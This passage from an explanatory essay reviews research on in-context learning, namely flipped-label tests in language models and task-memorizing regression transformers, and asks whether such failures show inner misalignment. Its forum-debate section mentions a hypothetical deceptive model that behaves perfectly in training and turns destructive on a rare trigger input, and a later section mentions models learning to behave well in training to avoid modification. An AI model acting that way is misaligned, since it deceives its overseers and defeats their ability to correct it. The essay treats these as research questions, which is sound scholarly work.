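They also compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below the level of random guessing. But Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". So instruction tuning had not damaged the models' ability to learn a labeling rule from examples, and they resisted a rule only when it contradicted what the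 words mean.

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) tested a remedy that fits the classifier results. Symbol tuning trains a model further on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols. It restored much of the ability to follow flipped labels that instruction tuning had reduced, even though the symbol-tuning data contained no flipped labels. Like Chan and colleagues' multiple labels and Kirsch and colleagues' shuffled labels, symbol tuning makes a label's usual meaning less useful during training, and the model relies more on the prompt.

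Longer prompts don't fully remove models' tendency to follow the ordinary meanings of labels. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, gave LLaMA and Falcon models as many examples as each setting allowed, and the models usually still performed significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) confirmed on other models that larger ones follow flipped examples more readily, with or without instruction tuning.

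### Small models since 2025

In recent tests, small language models sometimes followed the examples in the prompt and sometimes the labels' ordinary meanings. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks. When the prompt contained eight examples with flipped labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label for 52.6% of film-review snippets and the ordinary one for the rest.

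He concludes that examples in a prompt can't override the usual meanings of labels in models of this size. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this measure counts only answers that match both the correct label and the flipped one. The two always differ, so any model would score zero, including one that followed the flipped rule perfectly. The accuracy figures are more informative. On sentiment tasks, accuracy fell by only 5 to 10 points after one flipped example but by more than 40 after eight, so the model's answers were still changing at the longest prompts.

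Unlike the sentiment tasks, the tasks with more than two labels let a model give an answer that fits neither rule. The table below shows Krishna Kumar's figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight flipped examples. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the share of flipped labels expected if the model's departures from the correct label were spread evenly over the other labels.

| Task | Correct label | Flipped label | Neither | Flipped label if errors were even |
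|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 44% | 21% | 35% | 19% |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 54% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 59% | 27% | 14% | 21% |

On news topics and SNLI, the model chose the flipped label barely more often than any other wrong label. The flipped examples seem to have made its answers less accurate without teaching it the new rule. This looks more like a capability failure than like following either the prompt or the prior. Real errors are rarely spread evenly across the wrong labels, so this comparison is only a rough guide. On MNLI, there are signs that the model learned part of the rule.

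Eight examples may also be too few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a prompt as updating the model's belief about which rule applies. On a set of financial statements with three sentiment labels, this account's predictions of the flipped label's probability had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual values on held-out cases. The language model needed far more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona, as expected if the flipped rule starts with a low but nonzero prior probability.

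Models other than transformers can also follow flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also tested state-space models, which compress the prompt into a running summary, and hybrids of the two. All the models learned flipped labels from the prompt to some extent, although those with self-attention gained most from additional examples. Older recurrent networks also keep a running summary, but in Chan and colleagues' earlier experiments they never did better than guessing.

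Some tasks remain difficult for a model unless fine-tuning changes its weights. In one, the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting alone did very badly on this task, while methods that include fine-tuning did much better.

Models can also follow the prompt's labels too closely. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples all labeled "cat", and then a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51 to 86% when the examples had balanced labels. When the examples were labeled with five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42 to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%.

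Liu argues that this conflicts with Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, because varied nonsense should tell a Bayesian learner nothing. But it does tell the learner that answers in this prompt are nonsense words. Liu acknowledges that eight identical labels also fit the rule "always answer cat" perfectly. Liu's more useful result comes from decoding the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B as if they were the output. Those layers gave the right answer almost every time, and later layers overrode it. So in this case the wrong output doesn't mean that the model failed to recognize the dog.

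### Large models and false rules

Larger current models often follow the prompt even when it contradicts facts they should have learned in training. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,500 questions in seven fields, each preceded by a false rule and worked examples that follow it. In one, a user claims that the average net force on a moving object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by time. Three examples apply this formula. The question then asks for the actual average force on a 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 meters per second in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8.

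Li and colleagues counted only answers that matched either the false rule or the facts. Of these, the share that kept to the facts was:

| Model | Answers that kept to the facts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.6% |

Unlike a flipped-label test, this prompt states the rule as well as demonstrating it. Li and colleagues removed the examples and the statement in turn for base models of the Qwen3 family. Removing the examples raised the factual share by an average of 30 points, while removing only the statement raised it by 8, so the examples had more influence, at least in those models. As model size increased from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scores on a general test of in-context learning rose from 45% to 72%, while the factual share fell slightly, from 28% to 24%.

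Symbol tuning, which looked like a remedy in 2023, made some models worse on this test. It cut the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's factual share from 24% to 8%. Wei and colleagues treated following a flipped rule as a sign of ability, while Li and colleagues treat following a false one as an error. Both positions are reasonable because the right response depends on what the user wants. Li and colleagues' own training method, which includes cases where the demonstrated rule applies and cases where it doesn't, raised the factual share to 37%.

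Examples can also correct a model that relies too much on its prior. Models that process both images and text often answer "2" when asked how many legs are visible in a picture of a three-legged peacock. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first gave the models pictures of other animals with the correct leg counts, and used similar examples for color, shape, direction and position. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) gained 27.2 points on images that contradict expectations and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the contradictory images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gains were smaller and less concentrated on the contradictory images.

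If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of image. The larger models could apparently count the legs all along, but without examples they answered from their expectations about peacocks. On the counting task, though, the examples also lowered the two larger models' accuracy on ordinary animals by 6 to 7 points.

Instruction tuning still affects the balance between the prompt and prior knowledge, mostly in the direction that Wei and colleagues reported. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) used prompts that state a belief instead of demonstrating a rule. Base models were generally at least as likely as their tuned versions to go along with a belief that contradicted their knowledge, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B did so 18.1% more than its base model. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that tuned models resisted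 short false statements but still accepted a fluent false passage. The same attention heads handled the conflict before and after tuning, but the weight given to the prompt changed. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025), İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues reduced the strength of instruction tuning, which made the models better at learning from examples and somewhat worse at following instructions.

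### Why the comparison is weaker for language

Language models behave like the small classifiers in some ways, but a flipped-label result is much harder to interpret than a regression result. Researchers know exactly which tasks a model saw when it was trained on 64 vectors, but nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training text. Training frequencies for each model were unavailable to Wang, Wu and colleagues, so they had to infer each model's prior from its own answers. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) notes that, in tests of in-context learning generally, the overlap between pretraining and test data is often difficult to measure.

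A prompt with flipped labels is unusual, but it may not be out-of-distribution, because ordinary text contains sarcasm, games of opposites and codes that swap words. Research papers have also described flipped-label tests since at least 2023, and newer models may have trained on those papers. A model that follows flipped labels might therefore be learning the rule from the prompt or recognizing one it saw in training.

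Researchers also can't compute the optimal answer, because they don't know the prior probability of each rule. Suppose the ordinary meaning of "positive" is a million times more probable than the flipped one at the start. If the predictor treats labels as 95% reliable, each flipped example multiplies the odds in favor of the flipped rule by 0.95/0.05 = 19, so that rule becomes more probable after five examples. If it treats labels as only 60% reliable, each example multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the change takes 35 examples. With the 32 examples that Wei and colleagues used for two-class tasks, the second predictor would still favor the ordinary meaning.

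A model that keeps to the ordinary meaning of the labels might therefore be an ideal predictor that allows for unreliable labels. It might also give the flipped rule zero prior probability, as dMMSE does with a task outside its list. In regression, researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing the model's predictions with both formulas. In language, they would first have to guess the prior and the reliability of the labels, and if they could adjust those guesses freely enough, almost any result would look Bayesian.

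Even the training objective is less clear for a chatbot. The regression models minimized a single loss, so a researcher can calculate what that loss favors on a given prompt. A current chatbot has usually gone through next-word prediction, instruction tuning and often reinforcement learning. When it answers 24 newtons, the cause could be a habit of continuing patterns, a tendency to go along with the user, or a reasonable guess about what the user wants. A researcher can't tell from the answer alone which stage of training produced it, or whether it departs from what that stage rewarded.

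## Do these failures show a different inner objective?

For each failure in regression, researchers can ask whether the model departed from what the base objective favors. A large error on unfamiliar prompts doesn't show that it did, because at least four things could cause one:

1. The model does what the base objective favors, but the training prompts were too narrow for the use someone has in mind.
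2. The model fits the examples in the prompt by the right measure of error, but its inner optimizer works badly on them.
3. The model fits the examples competently, but under a different prior or penalty from the one that the base objective favors.
4. The model has no stable objective on such prompts, and its output depends on weights that training left more or less arbitrary.

Of these, a different prior or penalty comes closest to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective. Narrow data is a problem with the training set, while a poor optimizer and a missing objective are capability failures.

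Each explanation already has a candidate example. When a model trained on few tasks answers like dMMSE, its training data were too narrow. A gradient step whose size no longer suits the inputs is a poor optimizer. A model above the task-diversity threshold behaves as if its prior were broader than its list of training tasks, although this helps it. The erratic curves for sums of a line and a sinusoid may come from a model with no stable objective.

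### When a limit looks like a prior

Naim (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, traces some failures to the architecture. The models did polynomial regression on data without noise, so the examples in a prompt fully determined the function. They were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but got sharply worse when the inputs or the functions came from another distribution. Naim identifies two mechanisms. The outputs level off at fixed boundary values, which Naim links to the network's final normalization step. Attention also concentrates on a few examples, which limits how far the network can adapt to the prompt. Experiments that removed or altered parts of the network support both mechanisms.

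This is good evidence for capability failure in those models. It also means that an orderly wrong answer can have a dull cause. Take the earlier example of a model trained only on w = 1 and w = 3, with a long prompt generated by w = 10. Compare it with a model that works out w correctly but can't output anything above 6:

| Final input x | Correct answer | Prior allows only w = 1 or 3 | Correct w, outputs limited to 6 |
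|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |

At x = 2 both models output 6, which looks like reversion to the pretraining prior. Only their outputs at the other two inputs show that one of them has learned the right rule. If a test records a single answer per prompt, researchers could easily mistake a limit on the model's output for what it has learned about the task.

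### The three marks, finding by finding

The inner alignment worry predicts good behavior in training, competence that survives the shift, and one consistent aim that differs from the intended one. The main findings match this prediction to very different degrees:

| Finding | Good in training? | Competent after the shift? | Consistent, unintended aim? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
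| Few training tasks, new w (Raventós and colleagues) | Yes | At matching training tasks, not at regression | Yes, close to dMMSE | Narrow data |
| Many training tasks, new w (Raventós and colleagues) | Nearly | Yes | No, it solves the new task | No failure |
| Narrow cap, w outside it (Goddard and colleagues) | Yes | Not on the missing tasks | Unknown | Narrow data or no stable objective |
| Inputs from unused directions (Hill and colleagues) | Yes | No | None found | Poor optimizer or no stable objective |
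| Trained on one function class, tested on another (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | At fitting the training class | Probably | Narrow data |
| Even sum of a line and a sinusoid (Yadlowsky and colleagues) | Yes | No | None found | No stable objective |
| Flipped labels in language models (Wei and colleagues) | Hard to define | Depends on the model | Unclear | Unclear, since the prior is unknown |

Two rows come close to having all three marks, and both involve a model that responds to the prompt as if it were a familiar kind of problem. The memorizing regression model is better documented because researchers can write down the exact predictor it should resemble, dMMSE. The evidence for this resemblance is stronger on familiar tasks than on new ones. Raventós and colleagues say that models below the threshold move towards dMMSE with more data, "at least on tasks drawn from" the training list.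 For new tasks, the main evidence is that the transformer's error follows dMMSE's, including on the paths between training tasks. Two predictors with the same error usually give similar answers in such a setting, but their answers can differ.

The second mark is also harder to judge than the table suggests. Shah and colleagues require that the model be able to do the intended task in the new situation, given a better prompt or a little tuning. No prompt will make dMMSE do regression, because its estimate is always an average of listed tasks, so the judgment depends on how much tuning the network needs. If a memorizing model learned ridge regression in a small fraction of the steps an untrained network takes, it would count as having the ability and not using it. If it took just as long, the failure would be one of capability, even if its answers looked orderly.

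The path a model took through training might matter here. Carroll and colleagues' models trained on lists of intermediate length came close to ridge before they memorized, while those trained on very short lists never came close. If some of the earlier machinery survives in the weights, the models trained on intermediate lists would probably relearn ridge faster.

### The case for divergence

If a model has fully memorized a short list of tasks, no predictor could have a lower training loss. On a new task, it still answers systematically, as if the examples came from a task on its list. More examples make it more confident in the wrong answer. In the case with training tasks of +1 and −1 and a true w of 0.2, five examples bring the odds in favor of +1 to about 3,000 to 1. This behavior looks a lot like that of an agent that runs skilfully past the coin.

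The failure would also be hard to notice in advance. Carroll and colleagues point out that dMMSE and ridge both converge on the true w as the prompt gets longer, provided the true w is on the list. Testing only long prompts from familiar tasks would therefore show two models giving the same answers, even though the memorizing model would fail on every new task. On short familiar prompts their answers differ, but the memorizing model is more accurate, so comparing scores would favor it.

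The architecture doesn't explain the failures either. The same kind of network learns to solve new tasks when it is trained on more tasks. Some of Carroll and colleagues' networks had nearly learned to do so, then lost the ability with further training on the same data. If an agent lost a general skill this way while its training reward kept rising, a safety researcher would have reason to worry about what it had learned instead.

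### The case against

These failures are compatible with the model having exactly the objective it was trained on. dMMSE minimizes the base objective, so if the model reproduces dMMSE, it is doing what training favored and its inner objective has not diverged.

The CoinRun agent also scored well in training, but the coin always lay at the end of the level, so an agent that went for the coin and an agent that went for the wall would have earned about the same reward. In the regression setting, dMMSE and ridge get different losses when the list is short. With 8 dimensions, 4 examples give no information about half of the directions in which w can vary, so ridge's expected squared error is at least half that of always answering zero. If the list has 64 tasks, 4 examples are usually enough to single out the right one, so a network that did ridge regression would have a much higher loss than one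 that did dMMSE at every training step.

Training determined the memorizing model's answer, which was wrong for anyone who wanted regression in general, so the model is a poor example of training leaving the objective undetermined. Raventós and colleagues frame the problem this way, distinguishing a limited training distribution from an "ideal" one. They suggest that the ideal distribution for an AI assistant might be all the instructions we want it to follow. The fix in their experiments was to train on a larger set of tasks, which changes the base objective's optimum only slightly but changes the trained model a lot.

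A defender of the divergence reading could instead say that the base objective is squared error on any prompt, and that dMMSE does badly by that standard. But then every error on an unfamiliar prompt would count as divergence, including the gradient step that is too large for its inputs. dMMSE also does minimize squared error, given its prior. The prior is wrong about which tasks exist, which in everyday terms is a false belief rather than a different goal.

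The argument against divergence is weaker for the cap experiments, where something other than the loss determines how the model responds to long noise-free prompts from the missing region, much as in CoinRun. If the failing models' answers turned out to match the nearest task in the cap, those models would resemble the CoinRun agent more closely than dMMSE does.

### Departures that help

Models trained above the task-diversity threshold depart from the optimum of the base objective, and this departure lets them solve new tasks. Departure alone is therefore a poor definition of inner misalignment.

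Still, the result is only partly reassuring, because it shows that training can produce a solution that the loss disfavors, and that more data can move the model further towards it. In regression, that solution happens to be a general method. If the cause is a preference for simple solutions, as Wurgaft and colleagues propose, the outcome depends on whether the simple solution is the one people want. Ridge regression is simpler than a list of 30,000 vectors, but "go right" is arguably simpler than "find the coin", so the same preference could have helped to produce the CoinRun failure.

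### Why behavior doesn't fix an objective

Strictly speaking, we can't infer the model's objective from its answers, although the argument so far has assumed we can. Ridge regression minimizes the error on the examples plus a penalty, σ²|w|².

The weights in dMMSE also minimize an error plus a penalty:

Σ p_i E_i + 2σ² Σ p_i log(M p_i)

Here E_i is the squared error of listed task i on the examples, and M is the number of tasks. The first sum is the average error of the tasks, weighted by p_i. The second is zero when all tasks have equal weight and grows as the weight concentrates on a few of them. Both predictors therefore balance fitting the examples against a penalty for extreme solutions, but ridge can produce any vector, while dMMSE can only produce mixtures of the listed ones.

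dMMSE can be described as having either a different objective or the same objective with a smaller search space, because leaving a vector out of the search has the same effect as including it with an infinite penalty. The distinction would matter to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition separates the space an optimizer searches from the objective it uses, but no prompt could reveal the difference.

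A poor optimizer can likewise pass for a different penalty. Suppose w is a single number and every input is 1. With a suitable step size, each gradient step on the average squared error halves the distance to the least-squares answer, so two steps from zero give 75% of that answer. Ridge regression with a penalty of 4 gives n/(n + 4) of it:

| Examples | Two gradient steps | Ridge, penalty 4 | Penalty that would imitate the two steps |
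|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 75% | 75% | 4 |
| 36 | 75% | 90% | 12 |

With 12 examples, taking two gradient steps without a penalty gives the same predictions as fully minimizing the loss with one, so the model could be described as either a weak optimizer with no penalty or a perfect optimizer with a penalty. Other prompt lengths distinguish these descriptions if the penalty must stay the same. If it may change with the number of examples, it can reproduce the two gradient steps at every prompt length. In the extreme case, as in the bottle-cap problem, any predictor minimizes a penalty that is zero for its own answer and enormous for every other.

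The remedy is to state the candidate objective beforehand and hold it fixed across prompts. The comparison by Raventós and colleagues is informative because dMMSE and ridge meet both conditions. Explanations devised afterwards are weaker. For example, someone with enough freedom in choosing a prior could probably find one that makes the wide-cap transformers' answers Bayesian.

Even a perfect description of a model's predictions may not show how it makes them. In the Markov-chain transformers studied by Gibson and colleagues, the general solution looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and uses what followed to predict the next state. The memorizing solution averages information from the whole sequence into one summary and decodes it. But in a simplified model, the summarizing circuit could also generalize optimally under some architectures. Two networks could therefore make the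 same predictions on every sequence but differ in the internal structure that the definition of a mesa-optimizer depends on.

### What agreement between training runs says

The worry about inner objectives rests on the premise that training leaves them undetermined. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that the mesa-optimizer's objective and the training cost "only have to agree on the training data". It compares this to a classifier of cats and dogs that learns to call white animals dogs because that rule worked in training.

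This argument is logically right, but a training run also involves an architecture, an optimizer and a way of choosing the starting weights, and together these may lead to the same solution every time. Goddard and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated their runs with new starting weights and new tasks, so the solution in those experiments wasn't determined by chance.

Chance plays a larger part near a threshold. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same distribution of 94 Markov chains, varying only the random seed. Some formed the general solution early, and others hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps. With this many chains, the loss and data aren't enough to predict which kind of model training will produce. The seed matters little with many more or many fewer chains.

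Agreement between training runs is evidence that inner objectives don't vary randomly from run to run. This agreement isn't evidence that the objectives are the intended ones, because a hundred agents that all run past the coin would agree perfectly. It does mean that someone who finds a problem in a run that uses little compute could expect it to recur in one that uses much more, at least with a similar network and similar data.

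Comparing error rates isn't enough to establish agreement, though. Suppose two runs give estimates a and b of the true w. Their average squared error is

|(a + b)/2 − w|² + |a − b|²/4

The first term is the error the runs share, and the second comes from their disagreement. In the one-layer network that trained only on inputs along the first axis, the weight e for the second axis kept its initial value. On inputs along the second axis, a run that starts with e = 0 always predicts zero, and a run that starts with e = 2 predicts twice the right answer. Both have the same error, but the average of their predictions is exactly right, so all of the error comes from disagreement. If the runs had a wrong prior in common, they would have a large shared error and disagree little. Comparing a few repeated runs prediction by prediction would therefore help to separate an orderly unintended aim from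 weights that training never constrained.

### Is inner misalignment just bad generalization?

AI safety researchers have argued about these questions in online forums for years, often without data from regression. In one exchange, a commenter asked how an inner alignment failure differs from a failure to generalize, since it seems not to matter whether a network contains an optimizer if it does well on everything resembling its training data. Another participant agreed that inner alignment is part of robustness, the broader problem of behaving well in new situations, but considered it distinctive. Their example was a deceptive model that behaves perfectly in training and turns destructive only when it sees an input no ordinary test would include: the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge.

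On this view, inner alignment failures are the generalization failures in which the system stays competent. The distinction matters for an agent, because a competent agent with the wrong aim can do more damage than one that gets stuck. It matters much less for a regression model, where either kind of failure only produces a wrong number. Incompetent failures can even produce larger errors. Five badly scaled gradient steps gave errors millions of times larger than answering zero, whereas a model that reverts to familiar tasks gives answers within a familiar range.

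### Learning, or only conditioning on observations?

A second dispute began with agents trained by reinforcement learning on bandit problems, which resemble a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The agents kept improving within an episode after their weights were frozen, and some forum writers took this as a sign of mesa-optimization. A critic replied that this was to be expected, because the best policy for unknown machines has to take past payouts into account, just as a program playing Pong has to take the ball's position into account. The critic therefore saw the result as almost no evidence of an internal search, since good behavior in the training environment isn't enough to identify one.

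Others saw a continuum between applying learned rules and learning new ones. One writer gave the example of a model that predicts the weather. If rain always lasts two days, the model only has to learn that rule. If the length of rainy spells varies, it has to use recent days to judge the next one. If the rules themselves drift, a good predictor must keep working out which rules currently hold, and at some point this starts to look like a general learning algorithm. The writer also distinguished learning a new task from "task location", which is recognizing one of many tasks already learned.

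That distinction can be measured in regression. A memorizing model locates tasks it has already seen, while a model above the threshold solves tasks it wasn't trained on. But the critic's main point still holds, because ridge regression also conditions on observations, giving the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior. Learning new tasks from the prompt doesn't show whether a model searches for the answer or computes it by a fixed formula.

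*A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research* suggests that inner misalignment is less of a concern if in-context learning is Bayesian inference, and more of one if the model simulates gradient descent. It also says that the two accounts are compatible and that gradient descent can be interpreted as Bayesian inference. If both descriptions can be true of one network, choosing between them can't change how dangerous the network is. The danger could depend on whether the network evaluates alternatives against a criterion, and on what that criterion is about.

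### Fitting data and pursuing outcomes

The third dispute is over how relevant this is to dangerous AI. In the forum discussion of the 2022 gradient-descent work, one commenter argued that the danger comes from systems that rate their outputs by real-world consequences, and that most functions are safe to optimize, including squared error on the examples in a prompt. A respondent objected that the published definition of an optimizer doesn't mention consequences, and that ordinary gradient descent wouldn't qualify if it did.

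Both are right, since the first is about risk and the second is about terminology. A more useful answer in the same discussion separated two doubts about mesa-optimization. One is that building an optimizer inside a network would never be an efficient solution for training to reach. Transformers that carry out gradient steps weaken this doubt. The other is that nothing in particular about training would favor an optimizer that pursues outcomes instead of accuracy, and the regression results don't address this doubt.

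A regression model's answer has no effect on the next example, so training can't reward the model for influencing the world. The experiments can show how data and architecture affect which of several solutions a network learns, but not whether a network would learn to seek influence, or to behave well in training to avoid modification. Training an in-context learner whose predictions change later inputs would at least bring the experiments closer to a setting where those behaviors could be learned.

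### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

If behavior doesn't settle what the objective is, the natural next step is to change something inside the network. Gibson and colleagues did this with transformers that had memorized the Markov chains they were trained on. In these networks, the second attention layer averages information from the whole sequence into a "task vector", and the final block combines that vector with the current state to predict the next one. They took the task vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted according to chain B, even though every state it had read came from chain A.

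Further analysis indicated that the vector encodes the posterior over the training chains, not just the transition frequencies in the sequence. During training, the information it carried about the chain's identity grew towards the maximum of 6 bits for 64 chains. This is direct evidence that a memorizing network infers which known task it has been given and uses the result. At least for Markov chains, it supports the narrow-data explanation over the explanation that the network lacks a stable objective.

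*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar experiment on transformers that predict sequences generated by interacting agents. The networks represent a belief about the state of each agent. Replacing these beliefs with those from another sequence made the network predict the next item of that other sequence, and its predictions were almost as close to the exact Bayesian calculation as they are without the replacement. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions, which suggests that the network computes its predictions from the beliefs rather than merely storing a few pairings of beliefs and predictions.

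Both interventions replace the conclusion that a network draws from its prompt. They leave alone the prior it started from and the criterion by which it judges the fit, so they don't yet separate a false belief from a different objective. Changing those would leave different traces. In the example with training tasks of +1 and −1, the log odds in favor of +1 rise by 1.6 with every example:

log odds = prior log odds + 1.6 × number of examples

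Suppose a researcher finds the part of a network that stores the prior and shifts it to 100 to 1 against +1. The whole line should drop by 4.6, and the network should need about three more examples to reach the same conclusion. If the researcher instead makes the network penalize errors less heavily, for instance by doubling its assumed noise variance, the starting point should stay the same and each example should add only 0.8. If neither change cleanly produces the predicted effect, the network probably doesn't store a prior or a noise level as a separate quantity, and describing its "objective" would only summarize its behavior.

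Changing the measure of error would be a more demanding test. A participant in the discussion of the 2022 work asked whether a circuit that could switch between several losses would count as a genuine optimizer. Suppose the inputs are all 1 and the outputs are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. Without a penalty, minimizing squared error gives 2, minimizing absolute error gives 1, and minimizing the largest error gives 3.5. If adjusting one internal parameter moved a network's answer from 2 to 1 here, and made the corresponding change on many other prompts, that would be strong evidence that the network represents an objective and searches for what satisfies it. A network with a fixed least-squares formula would have no such parameter.
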